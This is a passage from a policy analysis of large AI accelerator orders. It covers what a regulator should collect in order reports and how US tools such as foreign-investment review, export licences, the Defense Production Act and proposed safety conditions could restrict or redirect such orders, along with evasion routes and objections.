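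TensorWave's agreement to supply OpenAI with 457 megawatts of AMD capacity is harder to count. Both companies are private, and neither disclosed the price, the sites or the number of chips. AMD is listed, but its filings would not necessarily describe a contract between two of its customers. Dina's *TensorWave will supply OpenAI with 457MW of AMD-powered AI capacity* (2026) says the agreement "falls under" OpenAI's existing partnership with AMD. An OpenAI executive said the agreement would advance that partnership. Nexithon Technologies' *TensorWave's 457 MW Is About 8% of the OpenAI-AMD Plan* (2026) reports that TensorWave described the deal as about 8 percent of the six-gigawatt programme, but the companies have not disclosed whether the capacity formally counts towards the six gigawatts.

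The answer changes the binding total more than the headline. The table assumes that the TensorWave contract is binding.

| Where the 457 megawatts belong | Planned AMD capacity | Binding AMD capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Inside AMD's first gigawatt | 6 gigawatts | 1 gigawatt |
| Inside the six gigawatts but after the first | 6 gigawatts | 1.457 gigawatts |
| On top of the six gigawatts | 6.457 gigawatts | 1.457 gigawatts |

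The companies' statements make the last row the least likely. The schedule is consistent with either of the other two. AMD's first gigawatt was due to start arriving in the second half of 2026, but deliveries could easily continue into 2027, and TensorWave's capacity starts in the first half of that year. An assessor who counts the TensorWave capacity separately could therefore overstate OpenAI's binding AMD orders by 46 percent.

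The two power figures also measure different things. TensorWave's 457 megawatts covers only computing equipment, according to Nexithon Technologies, while Fermi's 222 megawatts covered the whole facility. If cooling and electrical losses add 25 percent, TensorWave will need about 571 megawatts of site power, and Fermi's building would have held about 178 megawatts of equipment.

### What each report should contain

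These errors suggest most of the data a regulator should require:

- **The parties**, including the final user, the owner of the chips and any lender or guarantor.
- **Capacity**, with separate figures for firm orders, conditional orders and options, all in megawatts of computing equipment.
- **Hardware**, with the maker and generation, and the number of chips once the supplier knows it.
- **Delivery dates and sites**, with the date when each site should have power.
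- **Links to other orders**, including the reference number of any larger agreement that already includes the capacity.
- **Conditions and exits**, such as missing finance, notice periods and exclusivity clauses.

A single line in the report linking the order to other orders would have settled the TensorWave question. The routine report can omit prices unless the regulator also has to judge competition or financial risk. It can describe the buyer's purpose briefly, because a stated purpose such as "training and inference" is hard to verify and will often change before delivery.

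### Protecting trade secrets

Developers have good reason to object to disclosing this information. A list of future orders would show competitors when a company expects to train its next large model and which supplier it trusts. Sastry and colleagues warn that such a collection would attract commercial and foreign spies, and that staff who leave the regulator for a competing firm could take valuable knowledge with them. Orders also move share prices, so officials could use the information for insider trading.

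The simplest way to protect sensitive information is to collect less of it. A regulator doesn't need chip designs, model code or training data to count orders. It can store site addresses and delivery dates separately from company names, limit and log access, and bar staff from trading the companies' shares or taking jobs with them for a period after leaving. These measures reduce the risk but cannot remove it, so a government should not build the database unless it can secure it.

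A public list of orders could encourage other buyers to stock up, as news of OpenAI's memory letters may have done. Delayed totals for the whole industry would reveal less about any one company. They could also help with the problem Altman described, in which several chip makers each plan to meet the same demand. If the regulator has removed duplicates, its total would be a better guide for a foundry than the sum of its customers' forecasts.

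### Checking the reports

The regulator can first compare the two sides' reports of each order. It can then compare all orders for a year with the wafers and memory that chip makers have secured. If reported orders need far more than the factories can produce, some orders are duplicates or will arrive late. The regulator can also check grid connections, because a supplier cannot run 457 megawatts of equipment at sites with 200 megawatts of power.

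After delivery, inspectors can check a sample of serial numbers, as they would for a chip registry. Providers can also usually tell training from inference without reading the customer's data. Sastry and colleagues explain that inference clusters constantly exchange internet traffic with users, while training clusters mostly read data stored on site. A regulator needs to distinguish the two uses only if its rules treat them differently.

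Penalties have to be large enough to deter companies from breaking the rules. The fine that changed banks' behaviour in 1985 would be 0.0025 percent of the price of OpenAI's Cerebras contract. A penalty set as a share of the contract's value would be harder to treat as a business expense.

### Cost and surveillance

Reporting large chip orders should cost less than complying with know-your-customer rules in banking. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that American financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on compliance with financial crime rules in 2022, but banks have to check millions of customers. A 100-megawatt threshold would cover a few dozen contracts, whose terms the parties' lawyers have already written down. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, the US agency that oversees the banking rules, was allocated $229 million in the 2024 federal budget. An agency for chip orders with the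 same budget would cost about 0.3 percent of what Anthropic alone must pay in the year after September 2026. Delay could be a bigger problem than the expense, so the rule should require the parties to notify the regulator but not to wait for its approval before work begins.

A report on a gigawatt contract raises little concern about surveillance because it contains almost nothing about private individuals, apart from the directors and owners whom a know-your-customer check identifies. Location tracking in every chip and logs of what customers run are far more intrusive, and a government could extend them to ordinary users. Heim and colleagues recommend exempting small-scale computing and allowing courts and independent inspectors to review how officials use their powers.

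A government that receives reports of every large order could use them to put pressure on developers, favouring one company or punishing another. The law should therefore list the purposes for which officials may use the reports and require a separate legal decision before they block or redirect an order.

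## Choosing ways to restrict or redirect an order

A government that knows about a large chip order may want to stop it, delay it or send some of the chips to other users. The United States has several laws that affect chip deals, but most apply only when a deal involves a foreign investor, a foreign buyer or a defence need, so they give officials little power over an American developer that orders chips for use in the country.

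| Tool | Legal trigger | Procedure and speed | Precedent | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign-investment review | A foreign investor buys shares or special rights in a US business | Case review, usually several months | Rain AI and Cerebras | It covers the investment but not the chip order |
| Export licence | Chips leave the country, or their use abroad changes | A new rule can take effect at once; each licence takes weeks or months | Chip rules of January and November 2026 | Buyers rent chips elsewhere, and domestic orders need no licence |
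| Priority order | The government needs the goods for national defence | The supplier must accept or reject the order within about three weeks | Medical supplies in 2020; no known order for AI accelerators | Factories have no spare capacity |
| Safety condition | A new law, or a clause in the supply contract | Possibly years for a law, weeks for a clause | Nvidia's location tracking | The supplier gains little by enforcing it |
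| Public purchase | A budget and a willing seller | One to several years | Britain's Isambard-AI | The purchase is too small to matter |

### Foreign investors in Rain AI and Cerebras

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of several government departments, checks foreign investments for national security risks. It has 45 days for a first review and another 45 for an investigation, and companies often refile when they need more time. It can approve a deal, negotiate conditions or ask the president to block it.

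Prosperity7, a venture fund of the Saudi oil company Aramco, was a lead investor when Rain AI raised $25 million in 2022. CFIUS later told the fund to unwind the investment, according to Bloomberg News' *US Compels Saudi Fund to Exit AI Chip Startup Backed by Altman* (2023). EnterpriseAM reported that the fund sold its whole stake to Grep VC, an American investment firm.

Rain probably kept the money the fund had invested, because a sale of shares from one investor to another does not take cash out of the company. But Rain lost a wealthy shareholder that could have supported later funding rounds. The review had no known effect on Rain's customers. OpenAI's non-binding letter was about three years older than the Saudi investment, and Rain had no chip ready to sell. Rain's later failure to find a buyer for the company may have been unrelated to CFIUS.

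Cerebras depended far more on its foreign investor. The Abu Dhabi group G42 provided 87 percent of Cerebras's revenue in the first half of 2024 and had agreed to buy $335 million of its shares when Cerebras first filed for a share listing that September. Some American officials feared that Chinese companies might obtain advanced technology through G42. The two companies made the planned shares non-voting, and Cerebras announced at the end of March 2025 that CFIUS had cleared the investment.

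The review held up the listing for about six months, which was only part of the total delay. After the clearance, Cerebras waited another six months, raised $1.1 billion privately and withdrew its filing. It listed in May 2026, selling $5.55 billion of shares. By then, OpenAI's order had made Cerebras less dependent on G42, which remained a customer.

CFIUS changed the terms on which foreigners could own part of each chip company, but did not cancel a chip order in either case. CFIUS could affect a developer's order if a foreign fund paid for the chips in exchange for shares in the developer. Even then, the developer could look for another investor and keep the order.

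### The GAIN AI Act

The GAIN AI Act would have required chip makers to put American customers first to get a licence to export advanced chips to China or another listed country. Baker Botts' *“America First” for AI Chips* explains that a maker would have had to submit a "Certification of Priority for United States Customers". It would have had to fill all outstanding American orders first and could not have favoured foreign buyers. Transformer's *What the GAIN AI Act could mean for chip exports* notes that the bill covered chips as modest as the H20, which Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier limits on sales to China.

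The bill never became law. The Senate passed it in October 2025 as part of the annual defence bill, by 77 votes to 20 (Washington Technology, *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment*, 2025). *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (Khawam, 2026) reports that Congress dropped it from the final defence bill after lobbying by the White House and Nvidia.

Supporters of the GAIN AI Act wanted to stop American companies from having to wait behind Chinese ones for chips. CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness* objected that the bill also restricted older chips that posed no threat to national security. Another objection was that American buyers were short of things other than chips. Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* quotes Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, who said in October 2025 that the company had lacked space and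 power, not chips. That objection is weaker now, since Nvidia says demand for its chips exceeds supply.

During a shortage, a rule that puts every outstanding American order first comes close to an export ban. OpenAI and Anthropic order years ahead, so Nvidia might always have an American order left to fill. A developer could even order more than it needed to keep chips from Chinese competitors. A workable rule would have to count only orders due for delivery within a set period, and it should exclude letters of intent.

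### The January 2026 conditions on sales to China

A narrower version of the same idea did become law, through an export rule. Until January 2026, officials by default refused licences to sell Nvidia's H200 to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced this with case-by-case review for exporters that meet several conditions.

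| Subject | What the exporter must certify or provide |
|---|---|
| American orders | The exports will not delay any existing or new American order for the exporter's advanced chips, allowing for normal lead times |
| Foundry capacity | The exports will not use capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for American users |
| Volume | Exports of the chip to China and Macau will total no more than half of American shipments since its launch |
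| Testing | An independent American laboratory will check every shipment, if necessary by sampling |
| Users | The buyer will screen out military and other barred users, including those who rent the chips remotely |
| Models | A buyer that rents out the chips will not pass models trained on them to undisclosed users without permission |

The rule covers chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. TPP is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The H200 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800.

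The volume cap still allows large sales. Khawam estimates it at nearly 900,000 H200-equivalent chips, about twice what Chinese factories were expected to make in 2026. But the cap depends on past American sales of the same chip, so it will grow slowly once American buyers have moved to newer models.

The laboratory test must take place in the United States. Chips made in Taiwan must therefore enter the country before they go to China, and a separate proclamation put a 25 percent duty on certain imported chips, according to Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026). The test can confirm a chip's speed but not who will use it. Janet Egan and James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security found the exporter's promises hard to verify because a buyer can move chips once they are in China. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, defended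 the sales by arguing that the United States keeps some leverage if Chinese AI runs on American chips.

The rule still allows these sales, but Nvidia has stopped making them. Congress may soon tighten the law. Eastland reported on 4 December 2026, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, that leaders of both chambers had agreed to put three chip bills into the final defence package. One of them, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales to China of chips at the level of Nvidia's Blackwell generation for at least 18 months. The version Khawam described in March would also cancel existing licences and give Congress 30 days' notice of new ones for chips such as the H200. None of the three bills was law when Eastland wrote.

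### Licences for chips already abroad

In November 2026 the Commerce Department extended export controls to the use of chips after delivery. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a foreign data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP of computing to companies from China or other restricted countries. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the threshold at about 750 H200s. The chips in Nvidia's GB200 racks have a TPP of about 40,000 each, so about 300 of them would reach the threshold, using about 0.7 megawatts of site power on the assumptions used earlier.

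A data centre can also need a licence for chips it installed years ago. If it starts renting them to a Chinese company above the threshold, the law treats the change of use as a new transfer, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Data centres that already served such customers have until mid-February 2027 to obtain a licence, 90 days after the rule took effect on 19 November.

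Parts of the rule may not survive a court challenge. The department had advised that providing computing capacity was a service outside its export rules, and it had asked Congress for a law to change that. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that Congress never passed the law, so it is unclear whether the department can impose every part of the rule.

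### Emergency priority orders

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require an American company to accept a contract for national defence and perform it before its other contracts. Under the Commerce Department's regulations, a supplier must normally accept or reject such an order within 10 or 15 working days, depending on the order's priority rating. The Act also protects a supplier from damages if a priority order delays its work for another customer. OpenAI, for example, could probably not recover damages from AMD for such a delay.

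The president can also allocate materials and facilities. But he can control the general civilian market for a product only after finding that it is scarce and essential to national defence, and that defence needs cannot otherwise be met without serious disruption. A president could plausibly find that accelerators are scarce. It would be harder to use the Act to stop a developer from training a dangerous model, because the Act gives priority to defence needs and does not set safety standards for private buyers.

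The Defense Department routinely gives its contracts priority ratings, including some contracts for electronics, but there is no publicly known priority order for AI accelerators. President Biden used the Defense Production Act's information-gathering power to require AI developers to report on their training runs. President Trump has used other parts of the Act in 2026. In June he invoked a section that lets companies cooperate on munitions shortages, according to CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*. In October he used the Act to spend $150 million on petrol and diesel production.

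The main practical limit is a lack of spare capacity, as the fuel case shows. In CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas*, Gulf Oil adviser Tom Kloza said that refineries had no slack, so production could not rise "regardless of political will". Chip production has the same problem. A priority order would put the government first in Nvidia's queue without adding any wafers, and it would not bind TSMC's factories in Taiwan.

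### Safety conditions on supply

Safety conditions would make a developer's access to chips depend on how it builds or uses AI. Most of them are still proposals.

| Condition | Who proposes or uses it | How it would work |
|---|---|---|
| Run powerful models only in licensed data centres | Microsoft, in *Governing AI* (2023) | A regulator licenses the models and the sites, and can withdraw either licence |
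| Limit the computation that trains or runs an AI system | Anthony Aguirre, in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) | The law sets a cap, and chips need renewed permission to keep working |
| Require several parties to approve a risky training run | Heim and colleagues | Each party holds part of a digital key, and the run starts only when enough of them agree |
| Limit high-speed links between chips | Heim and colleagues | The maker builds the limit into the hardware |
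| Report the location of chips | Nvidia, for neoclouds outside the US | Customers must install tracking software |

Microsoft's proposal comes closest to a rule that suppliers serve only developers that meet set standards. It would require cloud providers to check for a licence before running a powerful model. Legislators should treat Microsoft's advice with some caution, because its large data centres could probably meet the conditions more easily than a small competitor's could.

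Aguirre proposes limiting each AI system to 10²⁰ operations a second. The old federal reporting threshold for clusters was the same, and one gigawatt of GB200 hardware has almost eleven times that capacity. Because the cap would apply to each system, a developer could still own more chips if it ran several separate systems. A cap on a developer's total chip holdings would be easier to check against purchase records, but it would also restrict a company that used its chips only for harmless work.

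Digital keys would give the public more control over a training run than a developer's promise would. Heim and colleagues compare the keys to the codes that prevent one person from launching a nuclear weapon. They call the idea speculative, and chips with limited networking did not exist when they wrote, so neither measure can protect against hardware that developers have already installed.

A contract clause could take effect sooner. According to Eastland, Nvidia announced in late November 2026 that neoclouds outside the United States must adopt its Fleet Intelligence software, which can show the location of processors for government audits. Nvidia and other companies in an industry group had previously called such tracking untested and possibly infeasible. The Chip Security Act, another bill in the defence package, would make this kind of monitoring a legal requirement.

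No chip maker is known to require developers to pass a safety test. A supplier could add this requirement to a contract by making each delivery depend on an outside evaluation of the developer's latest model. The supplier would have some power to enforce the clause while deliveries continued, but less after the last chips arrived, when it could withhold only support, updates and later generations of chips.

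The main weakness of voluntary clauses is that a chip maker has commercial reasons to deliver anyway. It would lose revenue by refusing, it may have guaranteed the customer's debt, and a competing supplier could take the order. An agreement among all the suppliers would remove those reasons but could break antitrust law. A legal duty on every supplier avoids both problems, so voluntary clauses are best used to test the wording.

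### Public buyers and compute reserves

Governments can redirect computing power by buying it for universities, safety researchers or public services. Britain spent £225 million (about $290 million at $1.30 to the pound) on the Isambard-AI supercomputer, or about 1.5 percent of the price of OpenAI's contract with Cerebras. In February 2025, the European Commission announced a larger plan, with €20 billion for AI "gigafactories". Each gigafactory would have about 100,000 advanced chips, less than a quarter of the number of accelerators in a one-gigawatt site.

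A government could obtain a useful amount of computing power without matching a private order by asking for a share of a project in return for public land or a subsidy. Two percent of a one-gigawatt project would give researchers about 8,640 accelerators, more than Isambard-AI's 5,448. At recent rents for Nvidia's newest systems, that share would cost the developer about $320 million a year. The agreement should specify when researchers can use the chips, because otherwise the developer could offer them only at night or when demand was low.

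Heim and colleagues describe a more ambitious option, in which one or more governments buy a large reserve of computing power and release it to speed up AI progress or withhold it to slow progress. At the same rents, keeping one gigawatt idle would cost about $16 billion a year. The purchase might also encourage chip makers to build more factories, which would weaken the effect of withholding within a few years. A reserve is more promising as a source of computing power for safety research, since that use doesn't depend on making chips scarce for everyone else.

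### A one-gigawatt order

Suppose an American developer orders one gigawatt of Nvidia accelerators, or 432,000 chips. It will install 800 megawatts in Texas and 200 in Malaysia and run both sites itself. A Gulf fund will pay part of the bill in exchange for shares in the developer.

| Tool | Before signing | Before shipment | After installation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign-investment review | Reshape the deal by removing the fund's votes or special rights | Delay it, if the developer needs the fund's money | Make the fund sell; the chips stay |
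| Export licence | No effect | No power over Texas; Malaysia needs only monthly reports | Stop large rentals to Chinese companies in Malaysia |
| Priority order | Delay the order by putting defence orders first | Delay it in the same way | Possibly require some computing services for defence |
| Safety law, if Congress passed one | Stop an unlicensed developer from ordering | Hold each delivery until the developer passes a test | Suspend use of the chips |
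| Supplier's own condition | Reshape the contract | Delay each delivery | Withhold support and future chips |
| Public purchase | Reserve a share | Buy some of the developer's places in the queue | Rent or buy idle chips |

No existing tool clearly allows officials to stop the Texas part of the order on the grounds that the developer's models might be dangerous. Officials could delay it, however. If Nvidia planned to deliver 36,000 accelerators a month to the developer and the Pentagon placed a priority order for 50,000, the developer would wait about six weeks longer, assuming Nvidia filled the Pentagon's order entirely from the developer's chips.

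The Malaysian part is easier to regulate, but the current rule barely restricts it. Advanced chips sent to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now normally need a licence. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that recipients with American headquarters are exempt if the required monthly reports are filed. The developer could therefore install 86,400 accelerators in Malaysia without a licence. The supplier would need a licence if a Malaysian company received the chips for its own use.

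The best time to act under a new safety law is usually before shipment. By then the regulator knows which chips are coming and can judge the developer's current models, and it can hold back one delivery without cancelling the rest. But the parties need to know the standard before they sign, because a late and unexpected ban would start a very expensive dispute over who pays. Jensen Huang's estimate of up to $200 billion for 4.25 gigawatts implies that one gigawatt could be worth up to $47 billion to Nvidia.

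### Evasion through rentals, intermediaries and offshore sites

Rules about buying or shipping chips do not by themselves stop anyone from renting them. The November rule closes much of this gap for Chinese companies, but a company could still get around it by splitting its rentals across data centres. If ten unconnected data centres each rented 700 H200s to the same Chinese company, it would have 7,000 chips, but every site would stay below the rule's threshold. The rule adds sites together if they share workloads, so the company could not openly train one model on all the chips, but it could still run finished models on them. A limit per customer across all sites would close this loophole.

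A domestic safety rule would face the same problem, because a developer that could not buy more accelerators might rent them from SpaceX or a neocloud. The rule would have to count owned, leased and rented capacity together, and cover cloud providers as well as chip makers.

Intermediaries make it harder to identify the user. The November rule covers computing that a company obtains through an intermediary. It also requires a licence when another customer uses the computing to train or supply models for a restricted company, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). Suppliers must ask foreign data centres about their customers' owners and treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign. These checks should catch careless evasion. A front company with false ownership records could still pass, so officials also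 need payment records and surprise inspections.

The new licence requirement covers five countries, so data-centre operators can avoid it by moving to another. The Commerce Department can add countries to the list, and it has threatened import restrictions on those that tolerate evasion. Host governments can also help. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, The Vanguard USA reported.

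An American developer could also go abroad to escape a domestic safety law. Its chips would then be exports, which would give the government a legal basis for new conditions. But officials would have to write those conditions, because the current exemption for American companies in the five countries does not depend on how safely the companies develop AI.

### Objections to restricting orders

**Restrictions may protect the largest companies.** Large companies can more easily pay for lawyers and inspections, and a limit on new orders helps whoever already has the most chips. The AI Overwatch Act, as Khawam described it, would exempt qualifying American cloud providers from some export licences, which would probably benefit Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle. An exemption for small-scale computing would spare startups the compliance costs, but it would not help a challenger that is about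 to exceed the exemption's threshold. A cap should therefore apply to total chip holdings instead of new orders, and an exemption should depend on security standards that a smaller provider can meet.

**Restrictions may deprive chip startups of money and customers.** Rain lost a major investor, and Cerebras had to wait for clearance while it depended on G42 for most of its revenue. Startups also have fewer American customers to replace lost exports. But Cerebras recovered after it changed the terms of G42's investment, which suggests that officials should try removing an investor's voting rights or access to technology before they order a sale. A deadline for decisions would also help. If a startup must lose a foreign customer for security reasons, the government could commit to buying chips that pass a technical test.

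**Restrictions may give the state too much power.** *The Defense Production Act* (Grabow, 2026) argues that presidents of both parties have turned the Act into a general tool for intervening in the economy. *Pentagon soll erwogen haben, Nvidia mit dem Defense Production Act zu Huangs* (Dobler, 2026) gives a recent example, citing a Washington Post report that the Pentagon considered using the Act to press Nvidia to bring back Huang, who had resigned as chief executive in November.

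Public consultation and the court review that Heim and colleagues recommend would reduce this danger, but the fastest tools have the fewest of these protections. The January export rule took effect the day it was published, without prior public comment, and the November rule invites comments only after it takes effect. Oversight by Congress can also be weak. The AI Overwatch Act borrows its notice procedure from the arms sales law, under which members have introduced about 300 resolutions to block sales, none of which has stopped one. A law that lets officials block a domestic chip order should therefore require them to publish their reasons, let the developer appeal quickly to a court, and make each block expire unless officials renew it.
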